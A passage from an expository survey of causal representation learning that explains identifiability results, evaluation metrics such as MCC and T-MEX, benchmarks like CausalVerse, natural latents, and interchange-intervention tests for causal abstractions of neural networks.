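4. The two contexts in a pair give the variable sufficiently different distributions: the ratio of their densities has a nonzero slope almost everywhere.
5. The samples within each context are independent.
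6. The learner knows the number of latent variables.

Under these assumptions, the learner recovers every latent variable up to reordering and a separate smooth, reversible function of each.

Comparing the two contexts in a pair isolates one variable. Suppose Z₁ follows N(0, 1) in the first context and N(1, 1) in the second. The other causal mechanisms and f are the same in both, so they cancel when we divide the second density by the first. The logarithm of the ratio is Z₁ − 1/2. A classifier trained to guess which context an image came from estimates this ratio, so it effectively learns Z₁ without images labelled with its value. If we instead compared an interventional context with the passive one, the ratio would generally also depend on the causes of Z₁.

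In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that such log-ratios underlie several identifiability theorems previously proved separately. They also ask when two models that agree in every observed context must agree in a new one. In some cases, establishing this agreement doesn't require identifying the latent variables. Let p₀ be the density of the data without treatment, and let p₁ and p₂ be the densities under two drugs given separately. If the log-ratio for both drugs together is the sum of their separate log-ratios, apart from a constant, then the density under both is proportional to p₁p₂/p₀. For example, if one drug moves a variable from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1) and the other to N(2, 1), the formula gives N(3, 1) for both together. The formula uses only the densities of measured data, so any two models that agree on those densities and satisfy the assumption make the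 same prediction, whatever their latent variables are.

### What the theorems leave open

Even when every assumption holds, the learner doesn't know the names, units or signs of the variables it has found. Consider the boiler, whose pressure A drives the gauge reading B := A + n. The theorems would treat different learned pairs as follows:

| Learned pair | Recovered up to order and scale? | Recovered up to order and a reversible function of each? |
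|---|---|---|
| −2B, 3A | Yes | Yes |
| A + A³, B | No | Yes |
| A, B − A | No | No |

In the first row, the learner has swapped the variables and changed their scales. The arrow still runs from the variable for the pressure to the one for the reading, but the size of the effect has changed from 1 to −2/3, since −2B = −(2/3)(3A) − 2n. The data therefore determine that the pressure affects the reading, but not the size of the effect in any physical unit.

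With smooth mixing, the learner may be unable to tell which of two actions raises a variable more on average. Suppose one action sets Z to 0 or 3 with equal probability, and another always sets it to 2. The second action gives Z the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But the first gives the higher average for Z + Z³, an equally acceptable version of the variable, at 15 against 10. Similarly, if a learner finds LDL and HDL in unknown units, adding its two numbers does not give total cholesterol.

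Interpreting the learned numbers as physical quantities therefore requires a few labelled examples. Acartürk and colleagues simulated a robot arm under conditions that met all six assumptions and trained their system on images without labels. They then used 1,000 labelled samples to convert each learned number into a joint angle. The typical (root-mean-square) error ranged from about 7 to 27 degrees across the six joints. A supervised system had errors of 7 to 22 degrees when trained with labels for 5% of the dataset (about 6,500 poses), and 2 to 6 degrees when trained with labels for the whole dataset.

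### Recovering groups of variables

If no action changes a variable on its own, the learner may still recover a group of variables that contains it. In 2022 Johann Brehmer and colleagues showed that pairs of measurements taken before and after a random, unknown intervention identify the latent causal model if interventions can target every latent variable individually. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) use the same kind of data but allow interventions on any sets of variables, and calculate how abstract a model can be recovered from those sets.

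In the cholesterol example, suppose that a scanner's images depend on LDL, HDL and the heart-disease score, and that the interventions are perfect:

| Sets of variables that interventions target | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|
| LDL alone, HDL alone, the score alone | All three variables |
| LDL and HDL together, the score alone | The pair (LDL, HDL) as a block, and the score |
| All three together | A single block, with no arrows |

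In the second row, an intervention on the score leaves LDL and HDL unchanged, so the learner can identify the two-dimensional block of the state that they form. But no intervention separates LDL from HDL, so their total and difference could describe the block equally well. The recovered model has one arrow, from the block to the score. Like a cluster DAG, it groups variables without merging their values. If someone later develops a drug that changes LDL alone, the learner can separate the two because the drug leaves HDL unchanged.

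Before-and-after measurements of the same case are often unavailable, for example in biology, where measuring a cell may destroy it. Acartürk and colleagues prove a result for unpaired data, in which each context is a separate sample. They recover a block containing every variable that some intervention targets, provided that the block also contains all the causes of its members and that the contexts change its distribution in as many independent directions as it has variables. The interventions can be soft and can target several variables at once.

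Log-ratios illustrate the second condition. Let LDL and HDL be independent, each following N(0, 1), and suppose that a drug raises the mean of both by 1. The log-ratio between the treated and passive contexts is LDL + HDL − 1, so comparing the two contexts reveals only total cholesterol, which does have a valid model for drugs of this kind. A second drug that raises mean LDL by 1 and lowers mean HDL by 1 gives LDL − HDL − 1, and the two log-ratios together determine the whole block.

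Acartürk and colleagues also tested the method on videos of a moving robot arm. These videos violate their theorem's assumptions because successive frames are not independent and movements that mainly affect one joint also move others slightly. They trained a network with 32 output numbers and reserved some of these for the variables that the interventions target. With their method, the reserved numbers predicted 61% of the variance in those variables, compared with 23% for a network trained only to reconstruct its input, but the proportion that all 32 numbers together could predict fell from 77% to 67%.

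Some results recover less of the causal graph. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024), Kun Zhang and colleagues allowed many mechanisms to change at once, without requiring any change to be a perfect intervention. Under assumptions about the sparsity of the graph and the variety of the changes, they recovered the *moralised* graph, which adds a link between any two variables that share an effect and removes all arrowheads. For cholesterol, this graph joins LDL, HDL and the score in a triangle, so it doesn't show which variables are causes. In 2025, Ng and colleagues proved that similarly general contexts can identify the full graph, including the direction of each arrow, if the latent mechanisms have a suitable form, such as additive noise.

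### Whether a learned block keeps its causal meaning

Two learners may recover the same block but store it differently. One might store LDL and HDL, and the other their total T and difference D = LDL − HDL. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* whether this changes what an intervention on the block means at a higher level.

Two learners can describe the same block of variables with different numbers. Suppose one recovers LDL and HDL, while the other recovers total cholesterol, T = LDL + HDL, and the difference, D = LDL − HDL. A high-level variable computed from the block keeps its meaning for both learners, provided that interventions set the whole block and the rule for computing the variable is adjusted to each learner's numbers. For example, 2·LDL − HDL becomes T/2 + 3D/2 for the second learner. Setting only the first number in the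 block has no such stable meaning, because that number is LDL for one learner and total cholesterol for the other.

Zaghw and colleagues prove that reversible changes within blocks, followed by reordering, preserve every constructive abstraction that computes each high-level variable from one block. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are binary and form separate blocks, but a learner stores Y₁, which records whether they differ, and Y₂ = X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 then means copying Y₂ into Y₁ rather than fixing a learned variable at a constant. Recovering X₁ also requires both Y₁ and Y₂, but constructive abstraction requires each high-level variable to have its own group of learned variables, and X₂ already uses Y₂.

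### The mean correlation coefficient

To measure how well a real system recovers the latent variables, researchers need data for which they know the true values. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

1. Calculate the correlation between every true variable and every learned one.
2. Match each true variable with a different learned variable so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible.
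3. Average the absolute correlations of the matched pairs.

Suppose the true variables Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and follow N(0, 1), and the learned ones are −2Z₂ and Z₁ + Z₂. The correlations are:

| | −2Z₂ | Z₁ + Z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 0 | 0.71 |
| Z₂ | −1 | 0.71 |

The best matching pairs Z₂ with −2Z₂ and Z₁ with Z₁ + Z₂, so the MCC is (1 + 0.71)/2 ≈ 0.85. The MCC ignores order, sign and scale, as the linear theorem requires, so it is below 1 only because the second learned variable, Z₁ + Z₂, is a mixture.

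The learned pair Z₁ + Z₁³ and Z₂ + Z₂³ also has an MCC of 0.85. It is a perfect recovery by the standard of the theorem for smooth mixing, but ordinary correlation measures only linear association, so the pair scores below 1. Because the boiler's pressure and gauge reading are correlated, a system that stored the reading twice and had no separate record of the pressure would also score 0.85. An MCC below 1 therefore doesn't show what kind of error the learner has made.

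### CausalVerse

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built the *CausalVerse* benchmark from simulations so that they would know the latent variables behind its realistic-looking images. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes. Four scenes show people in rooms, ten show physical processes such as a cylinder compressing a spring, five show robots handling objects, and five show traffic. The number of latent variables ranges from 3 to 129. Users can also change the simulations, for instance to add contexts that a particular theorem requires.

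Chen and colleagues first tested methods on three kinds of images without making the data meet each method's assumptions. Besides the MCC, they calculated R², the proportion of variance in the true variables that the learned ones can predict when used together. The averages were:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
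| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise different views of the same image, preserved nearly all the information about the latent variables but did not separate them. This is partly by design, because it and the multiview method both aim to recover blocks of latent variables. The sufficient-change method relies on differences between contexts, and its theory requires more than twice as many contexts as there are changing latent variables. The data had only four contexts, which was too few. The method's MCC rose clearly when Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough contexts. On two video scenes, none of five methods designed for sequences scored above 0.26.

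Li, Sun and colleagues found that the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the training task. They used CausalVerse to combine causal constraints with different tasks, such as reconstructing an image or predicting a hidden part of it.

All these scores compare the learned variables with a list that people wrote. CausalVerse bases each scene's variables and causal structure on what it calls "human domain expertise", and rendering software then produces images to match. CausalVerse acknowledges that handcrafted structures may miss some of the complexity and ambiguity of real systems. Choosing the variables also sets the level of detail. In the traffic scenes, for example, the variables include the positions of individual vehicles and the weather, although the weather could be split into rain, cloud and wind.

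A system that learns variables at a different level from the benchmark's scores lower, even if its variables are accurate. Suppose a benchmark lists total cholesterol as a true variable and a system learns LDL and HDL separately. If the two are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the total, so the system scores 0.71 on that variable although it has recovered more detail than the benchmark requires. A system can also score lower by learning different variables at the same level. Acartürk and colleagues chose joint angles to describe their robot arm, so a system that instead learned the position and orientation of the hand would score worse, even where these determine every angle.

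## Choosing the variables against which a representation is judged

A system might learn the position of a robot's hand instead of its joint angles. Whether it should get a low score for this depends on what the variables are for. If they are meant to predict the effects of actions, a researcher can test those predictions directly and accept any variables that pass. An agreed list of variables may work better for comparing systems or operating a known device.

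### A definition without true variables

Jørgensen and colleagues define a causal representation by its predictions, without reference to the variables that generated the data. The definition is relative to a set of interventions and an interpretation, which is a rule for which actions count as which interventions. A representation is causal if some causal Bayesian network over its variables is interventionally valid for that set and interpretation. The network must fit the passive data and correctly predict the result of every action that counts as one of the interventions.

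Many representations of one process can meet this definition. In the continuous cholesterol example, the heart-disease score is 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. Suppose that the available treatments shift mean LDL and mean HDL by any amounts, and that only perfect interventions are acceptable. Four of the following five representations are then causal:

| Representation | Is there a valid model? | What the model can predict |
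|---|---|---|
| LDL, HDL and the score | Yes | The effect of every shift on all three |
| T = LDL + HDL, D = LDL − HDL and the score | Yes, with score := T/2 + 3D/2 + noise | The same effects, in other variables |
| 2·LDL − HDL and the score | Yes | The score, but not LDL or HDL |
| Total cholesterol and the score | No | – |
| The number 0, whatever the data | Yes | Nothing of interest |

For example, raising LDL by 1 raises both T and D by 1. The model in the second row then correctly predicts that the score will rise by 1/2 + 3/2 = 2.

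Any single number computed from the data is also a causal representation, whether the interpretation allows only perfect interventions or only single-variable ones. For example, the average brightness of a photograph is a causal representation of what the photograph shows. With one variable, an action counts as an intervention when it gives the variable the distribution the intervention specifies, and the model predicts that same distribution.

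Changes of scale also preserve validity. The identifiability theorems for smooth mixing identify the latent variables only up to their order and a reversible function of each. If every available action intervenes on a single assumed latent variable, every set of variables that the theorems leave open also has a valid model under the single-variable interpretation. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that choosing one of these sets as the "ground truth" is arbitrary. They also question a remark by von Kügelgen and colleagues that exact predictions are impossible because the scale is unknown. If a learner stores the boiler's pressure A as H = 3A, an action that sets H to 15 is as easy to recognise as one that sets A to 5, and a model in terms of H predicts its effects just as precisely.

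### Recovered variables, wrong predictions

A learner can also recover the assumed latent variables and still make false predictions. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two latent variables A and B each have variance 1, and three actions are available:

| Action | Mean of A | Mean of B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
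| Third | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the model A → B, A follows N(0, 1), and B follows N(a/2, 3/4) when A = a. The first action is a perfect intervention on A, and the second is one on B. Suppose the measured data are a reversible linear mixture of A and B, and the learner has only the passive data and the results of the first two actions. Squires and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the learner can recover A, B and the arrow, up to order and scale. The learner's mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the usual score for recovering latent variables, would be 1.

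After the third action, A follows N(1, 1), as it did after the first, and B still depends on A. Under both the single-variable and the perfect-intervention interpretations, the third action is therefore the same intervention on A as the first. The model predicts a mean of 1/2 for B under this intervention, but the actual mean is 1 because the third action also raises B by 1/2 at every value of A.

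The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the variables can be recovered from the contexts in the data. But a new drug or policy is often an action that did not occur in any earlier context. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that valid predictions require assumptions about every action people might take, not only those in the training data. One could defend the model by saying that the third action was really two interventions, but the same kind of defence could be made after any failed prediction.

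### A valid model with a low score

Conversely, a learner can miss the assumed latent variables and still correctly predict the effects of every available action. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, X₃ := X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent and each follows N(0, 1). People can fix X₁, X₂ or both at any values. Under the single-variable interpretation, the model with all three variables fails because fixing X₁ at 1 and X₂ at 2 counts as do(X₁ = 1), for which the model predicts that X₂ will still vary.

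Suppose that a learner returns only Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃, with the model Y₂ := Y₁ + noise. The actions have these effects:

| Action | Distribution of Y₁ | Distribution of Y₂ when Y₁ = y |
|---|---|---|
| None | N(0, 2) | N(y, 1) |
| Fix X₁ at 1 | N(1, 1) | N(y, 1) |
| Fix X₂ at 2 | N(2, 1) | N(y, 1) |
| Fix X₁ at 1 and X₂ at 2 | Always 3 | N(y, 1) |

Every action changes the distribution of Y₁ and leaves the mechanism for Y₂ unchanged, so the two-variable model predicts all their effects correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it is still not a τ-abstraction of the three-variable model. They see this as a reason to use high-level models even when a detailed one is available.

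A benchmark that lists X₁, X₂ and X₃ as the true variables would rate this learner poorly. The following calculation is only an illustration, and Jørgensen and colleagues do not score the example themselves. Y₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with X₁ and with X₂, and Y₂ has a correlation of 1 with X₃. The best one-to-one matching pairs Y₂ with X₃ and Y₁ with either X₁ or X₂. One true variable has no partner and counts as 0, so the MCC is

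(0.71 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.57.

A learner that returned X₁, X₂ and X₃ would score 1, although its model fails for the joint action.

The lower score reflects a real loss, because nobody can work out X₁ or X₂ from their sum. The three-variable model also passes if only perfect interventions are acceptable, or if nobody can fix X₁ and X₂ together. So the MCC measures how much of a chosen description the learner recovered, which can differ greatly from how well the learner's own model predicts.

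### The case for a fixed list

People sometimes need the finer variables. A low score would be right for a learner that returned total cholesterol instead of LDL and HDL, because no valid causal model relates the total to the heart-disease score. Even 2·LDL − HDL, which does have a valid model, wouldn't help a doctor whose patient is at risk of a different disease that HDL alone causes.

For a simulator or a manufactured device, the list of true variables need not be arbitrary. An engineer who built a machine with five controls knows what each one sets and can change one without touching the others. These controls are natural targets for a learner because they correspond to the actions an operator can take. A programmer can likewise change one parameter of a simulation without changing the rest.

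Shared targets also let researchers compare methods. If researchers could choose the variables after training, they could nearly always find some quantity that the learned numbers track. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, add that researchers have a conflict of interest when they validate a method only on synthetic data they produced. They argue for benchmarks that don't favour any particular method, and built one from a real optical device.

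The device is a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. Its five inputs are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from causal models they had written themselves and recorded the resulting images and sensor readings. The causal relations between the inputs were artificial, but a real physical process, the mixing function, turned the inputs into measurements. The mixing function is fairly simple. Pixel values are roughly proportional to the lamp settings except where the image is overexposed, and the filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the difference between their angles. Reflections at the edge of the image reveal the individual angles. A network trained with labels could recover all five inputs from new images, so the images contained enough information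 to determine them.

The researchers tested three methods on these data and on images from a noise-free simulator of the same device. A contrastive method that Simon Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023 assumes linear causal relations and one intervention on each latent variable. The experiment met both conditions and used 10,000 images from each of six contexts. CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from sequences and requires labels showing which variable each intervention targets.

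| Method and measure | Ideal value | Real device | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph's arrows | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² with the matching input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² with any other input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The choice of true variables can't explain why the contrastive method did so much worse on the real device, because the inputs and interventions were the same both times. Gamella and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. The real lamp flickers and the sensors make errors, whereas the method assumes that the same inputs always give exactly the same image. On the real images, five runs from different starting values also produced very different causal graphs. CITRIS failed even without the noise, which suggests that training is part of its problem.

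The third method, which Dingling Yao and colleagues published in 2024, searches for latent variables that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors, but not the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although each angle sensor's reading was almost perfectly correlated with the true angle. The part of the system that processed the images missed the angles, even though the labelled network found them with the same architecture.

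A failure on such a simple device is more informative than a success would be, because a method that can't recover the settings of a lamp and two filters is unlikely to recover the state of a cell, while one that can may still fail on the cell. The experiment also doesn't test whether the causal assumptions about the latent variables hold in nature.

### Learned variables as measurements

A representation can be judged against a fixed list of true variables without having one learned variable for each. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat learned variables as measurements of causal variables that a researcher has chosen. Each learned variable is a function of some of the causal variables, and the researcher says in advance which ones. If it should depend on only one, it measures that variable "exclusively".

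How good a measurement has to be depends on the question. Yao and colleagues call a set of measurements causally valid for a calculation if replacing the true variables with the measurements leaves the answer unchanged. For example, estimating the average effect of a treatment on an outcome may require adjusting for several common causes. The learned variables may mix these causes if the mixture is reversible, because adjusting for the mixture is then equivalent to adjusting for the originals. But even a reversible transformation of the outcome can change the answer. If a learner stores the outcome Z as Z + Z³, the average effect on the stored number is not the average effect on Z.

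Yao and colleagues' score, T-MEX, checks the researcher's expectations in three steps:

1. For each learned variable, list the causal variables it should depend on.
2. For each pair of a learned and a causal variable, test whether the two are independent once the values of all the other causal variables are known.
3. Count the pairs for which the test contradicts the list.

A perfect score is 0, but chance can raise it. If two pairs should be independent and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a perfect learner's expected score is up to 0.1.

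The second step is necessary because causal variables correlate with each other. Suppose a learned variable equals the boiler's pressure. Its R² is 1 with the pressure and 1/2 with the gauge reading, and a more accurate gauge could raise the second value to 0.99. R² measures how well one variable predicts another, so it is weak evidence of which variable the learner has stored. T-MEX avoids this problem because the learned variable adds no information about the reading once the pressure is known.

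Correlated variables also make the MCC less sensitive to mixing. If two variables are independent and have equal variance, a learner that stores 2Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ + 2Z₂ scores 0.89, but the same mixtures score 0.99 if the variables have a correlation of 0.9. Yao and colleagues state that the MCC of such linear mixtures is exactly 1, but this is true only if the variables are perfectly correlated.

In a simulation, Yao and colleagues used a learned variable to adjust for a hidden common cause, Z₁, while estimating the effect of one measured variable on another. The input to the learner also depended on two other hidden variables, Z₂ and Z₃. They compared a well-trained model, a poorly trained one, and a version of the first with Z₂ and Z₃ deliberately mixed in:

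| Learned variable | T-MEX | R² with Z₁ | R² with Z₂ | R² with Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Z₂ and Z₃ mixed in | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Each row averages 50 simulated datasets. Mixing in Z₂ and Z₃ raised both T-MEX and the error in the estimated effect. It also lowered the R² for Z₂ and Z₃, so someone relying on R² could have thought that the learned variable had become purer.

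Yao and colleagues also used videos of ants from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how often ants groom each other. A classifier that labels the videos should depend on the exposure only through the grooming itself. Otherwise its labels could differ between the groups even when the ants' behaviour doesn't. The researchers scored 2,400 models. Among those with an accuracy above 80%, models with a T-MEX of 0 had a smaller average error in the estimated effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047), so high accuracy alone didn't guarantee a good estimate.

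This approach treats the learner that returned X₁ + X₂ and X₃ more fairly than the MCC does. If a researcher expects the first learned variable to depend on X₁ and X₂ and the second on X₃ alone, the learner passes every test, apart from chance errors. But somebody still has to choose X₁, X₂ and X₃ and measure them alongside the learned variables. T-MEX only tests whether a learner measures the chosen variables, so it can't show whether they were a good choice. The chosen variables must also be at the same level of detail. If they include LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, any two of these determine the third, so step 2 finds every learned variable independent of all three.

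### Judging whole blocks

A benchmark can also relax the comparison by judging learned variables in blocks. Zaghw and colleagues proved that reversible changes within blocks preserve every constructive abstraction that computes each high-level variable from one whole block. There is therefore no reason to penalise a learner for storing LDL and HDL as their total and difference if the high-level model uses the pair as a whole. The theorem assumes that both models are deterministic, that the abstraction is exact, and that someone has already divided the learned variables into blocks and matched each block to a high-level variable.

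The theorem covers all high-level models with the given blocks, but a learner may need to support only one. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables in two blocks, (X₁, X₂) and (X₃, X₄), where the high-level model records only whether the two members of each block differ. Suppose a learner stores whether X₁ differs from X₃, whether X₂ differs from X₃, and the values of X₃ and X₄. This mixes the two blocks, so the learner fails the general standard. But its first two stored values differ exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ, because X₃ affects both in the same way. The learner therefore still supports this high-level model, and a test of the blocks alone would reject a learner that is good enough for the task.

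Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer interventions between networks. They trained 11 autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on synthetic data with two concepts. Each concept shared its block with a second quantity that the high-level model ignored, so setting the concept left the block partly undetermined, just as setting total cholesterol leaves LDL and HDL undetermined. The researchers therefore chose the nearest block value that gave the concept its intended value. They made this edit in one network and translated it into the others, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

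This was a favourable test because the networks' structure matched the process that generated the data, the researchers used labelled examples to locate the concepts, and they excluded six of the ten recipient networks for reconstructing the data poorly. The experiment shows that a block can keep its meaning across networks once someone has identified it, but it doesn't provide a way to find the blocks.

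### Choosing among valid representations

Since the number 0 meets the definition of a causal representation, validity can't be the only requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues list several other requirements and think the choice between them has been neglected. They suggest that identifiability theory could study whether all the best solutions to a learning problem share the desired properties, rather than whether they match one "true" set of latent variables. This might make learning easier, because the solutions could differ in ways that don't matter.

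One possible requirement is that people can carry out the model's interventions, ideally on each variable separately. This excludes the number 0, which no action can change. It can also help choose between sets of variables that are otherwise equally good. If one drug changes only LDL and another changes only HDL, then LDL and HDL are better variables than their total and difference. But new drugs could reverse this preference. Requiring a separate intervention for each variable also excludes useful variables that nobody can change, such as a patient's age.

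One could instead require that the representation lose little information. This also rules out the number 0 as a representation, but it favours detail whether or not the detail matters, and the original pixels meet it perfectly because they lose nothing. It also cannot distinguish LDL and HDL from their total and difference, because each pair can be calculated from the other.

Researchers can leave out irrelevant detail by judging a representation by its usefulness for a given task. Someone who only wants to predict heart disease can use 2·LDL − HDL and ignore everything else. Researchers can also fix the number of variables in advance or require the representation to include a particular quantity. But a representation chosen for one task may fail at the next. A model that many people will use for unforeseen tasks needs variables that suit more than one task.

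The philosopher James Woodward has proposed more general criteria. Among other things, a variable should be a clear target for intervention, changing it should have unambiguous effects, and it should be possible to set each variable whatever the values of the others. Total cholesterol fails the second of these because its effects are ambiguous. The hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else fail the third because they must add up to 24. However, more than one set of variables can meet the criteria. The positions of two particles, P₁ and P₂, meet all three, and so do C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂ if someone can act on them directly. Deciding what counts as a clear target also requires an interpretation of actions, so the criteria can't replace that interpretation.

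Effective information, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used to argue for high-level models, measures how much information a cause provides about its effect at each level of description when someone sets the cause to each of its possible values equally often. In the game with six positions, a person gains 1 at odd-numbered positions and loses 1 at even-numbered ones. The position provides 1 bit of information about the reward, since it determines which of two equally likely results occurs. The side, left or right, provides only 0.08 bits. A variable that records whether the position is odd or even also provides 1 bit, and it has two values instead of six.

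The main weakness of effective information is that it depends on how finely someone has divided the possible values. Suppose a more detailed map divides position 1 into ten spots, all of which give a gain. Of the resulting 15 spots, 12 give a gain, so choosing evenly among them lowers the effective information of the detailed description to 0.72 bits. The odd-or-even variable still provides 1 bit and now looks better, although the game hasn't changed. People may also have no reason or means to set all the values equally often.

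### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a criterion based on whether other people's models must contain the same variable. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each person's latent variable must account for the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever Bob has chosen. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly when her variable is a *natural latent*, which requires two properties:

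- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent variable is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium. Either region alone is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no information about the motion of those in the other.

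Once the value of Bob's variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's variable can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given Bob's variable, the two results are independent but always equal, so neither can vary, which means Bob's variable determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is determined by any latent variable Bob could use. Bob could use X₁, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, so X₁ must determine Alice's variable. By the same argument, so must X₂. Therefore, if Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's variable into their own.

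Small departures from the two conditions cause only small errors in translation. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

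Often, however, no natural latent exists. The boiler's pressure and gauge reading, for example, have none that meets the conditions exactly. Every reading is possible at every pressure, so the only quantity that can be computed exactly both from the pressure alone and from the reading alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain their correlation.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the observations. The two particles' positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent, so a constant is a natural latent between them. If Alice and Bob instead divide the same information into C and D, which are correlated, no exact natural latent exists. The result depends on the division they start from, so the criterion can't settle which division to use.

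The most serious limitation for causal modelling is that the conditions concern only passive data. Suppose two people know the result of a football match, and what they know is otherwise unrelated. The result is a natural latent between what each of them knows, whether both heard it on the radio or the first person told the second. But if somebody had given the first person a false result, the second would have been misled only if they had heard it from the first.

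## Causal abstractions of neural networks

Planting a false football result in one person's mind to see whether another person is misled is hard, but the equivalent experiment on an artificial neural network is easy. A network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. Anyone who has the program can read every activation, set any of them to any value and rerun the rest of the computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose detailed variables nobody can measure or manipulate so precisely.

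The network itself is the low-level causal model, so that model is not in dispute. There is also no further regress over which actions count as interventions. But a long list of weights and activations explains little to a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, therefore look for a high-level model with a few understandable variables, which they usually call an algorithm. If several algorithms fit the same network, it can't be because the low-level model is unknown.

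### Swapping activations between two inputs

Atticus Geiger and three colleagues introduced the standard test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It works as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm that solves the network's task and has at least one intermediate variable.
2. Align each intermediate variable with a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. Then run the base again, but replace the activations of the aligned part with those from the source.
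4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

The swap is an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes P = x + y, then adds z. The base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). P is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12 after the swap. The network passes if it also outputs 12 when the activations aligned with P come from the source.

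This pair of inputs can't show which two numbers the network adds first, however. An algorithm that starts with y + z gives 11 + 1 = 12, and one that starts with x + z gives 10 + 2 = 12. A source of (2, 4, 8) separates them:

| Intermediate variable | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 14 |

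Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

If the aligned activations actually hold y + z, the algorithm that computes x + y first will still predict the network's output after a swap whenever x − z is the same in the base and source inputs. If the numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, this happens in 6.7% of pairs. When the output is only yes or no, the predicted and actual outputs can match about half the time even if the swap is meaningless, so a given score is weaker evidence.

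An IIA of 1 is also a weaker condition than constructive abstraction, because the test uses only activations that some input produces. Lorenz and Tull define a separate notion, *interchange abstraction*, for agreement limited to such states.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers, x, y and z, perfectly. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y scored higher than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it processes y. However, none of the three partial sums fitted any of these layers perfectly. The only algorithm that scored 1 in every layer was the one whose intermediate variable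 is the total, and that algorithm doesn't explain how the network adds.

### Concepts spread across neurons

Constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, but a network may spread one concept over many neurons that also carry other concepts. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations holds a concept and their difference holds something else. The base activations are (3, 1) and the source activations are (5, 5). Copying the concept from the source changes the sum from 4 to 10 and keeps the difference at 2, which gives (6, 4), so neither neuron takes its source value of 5.

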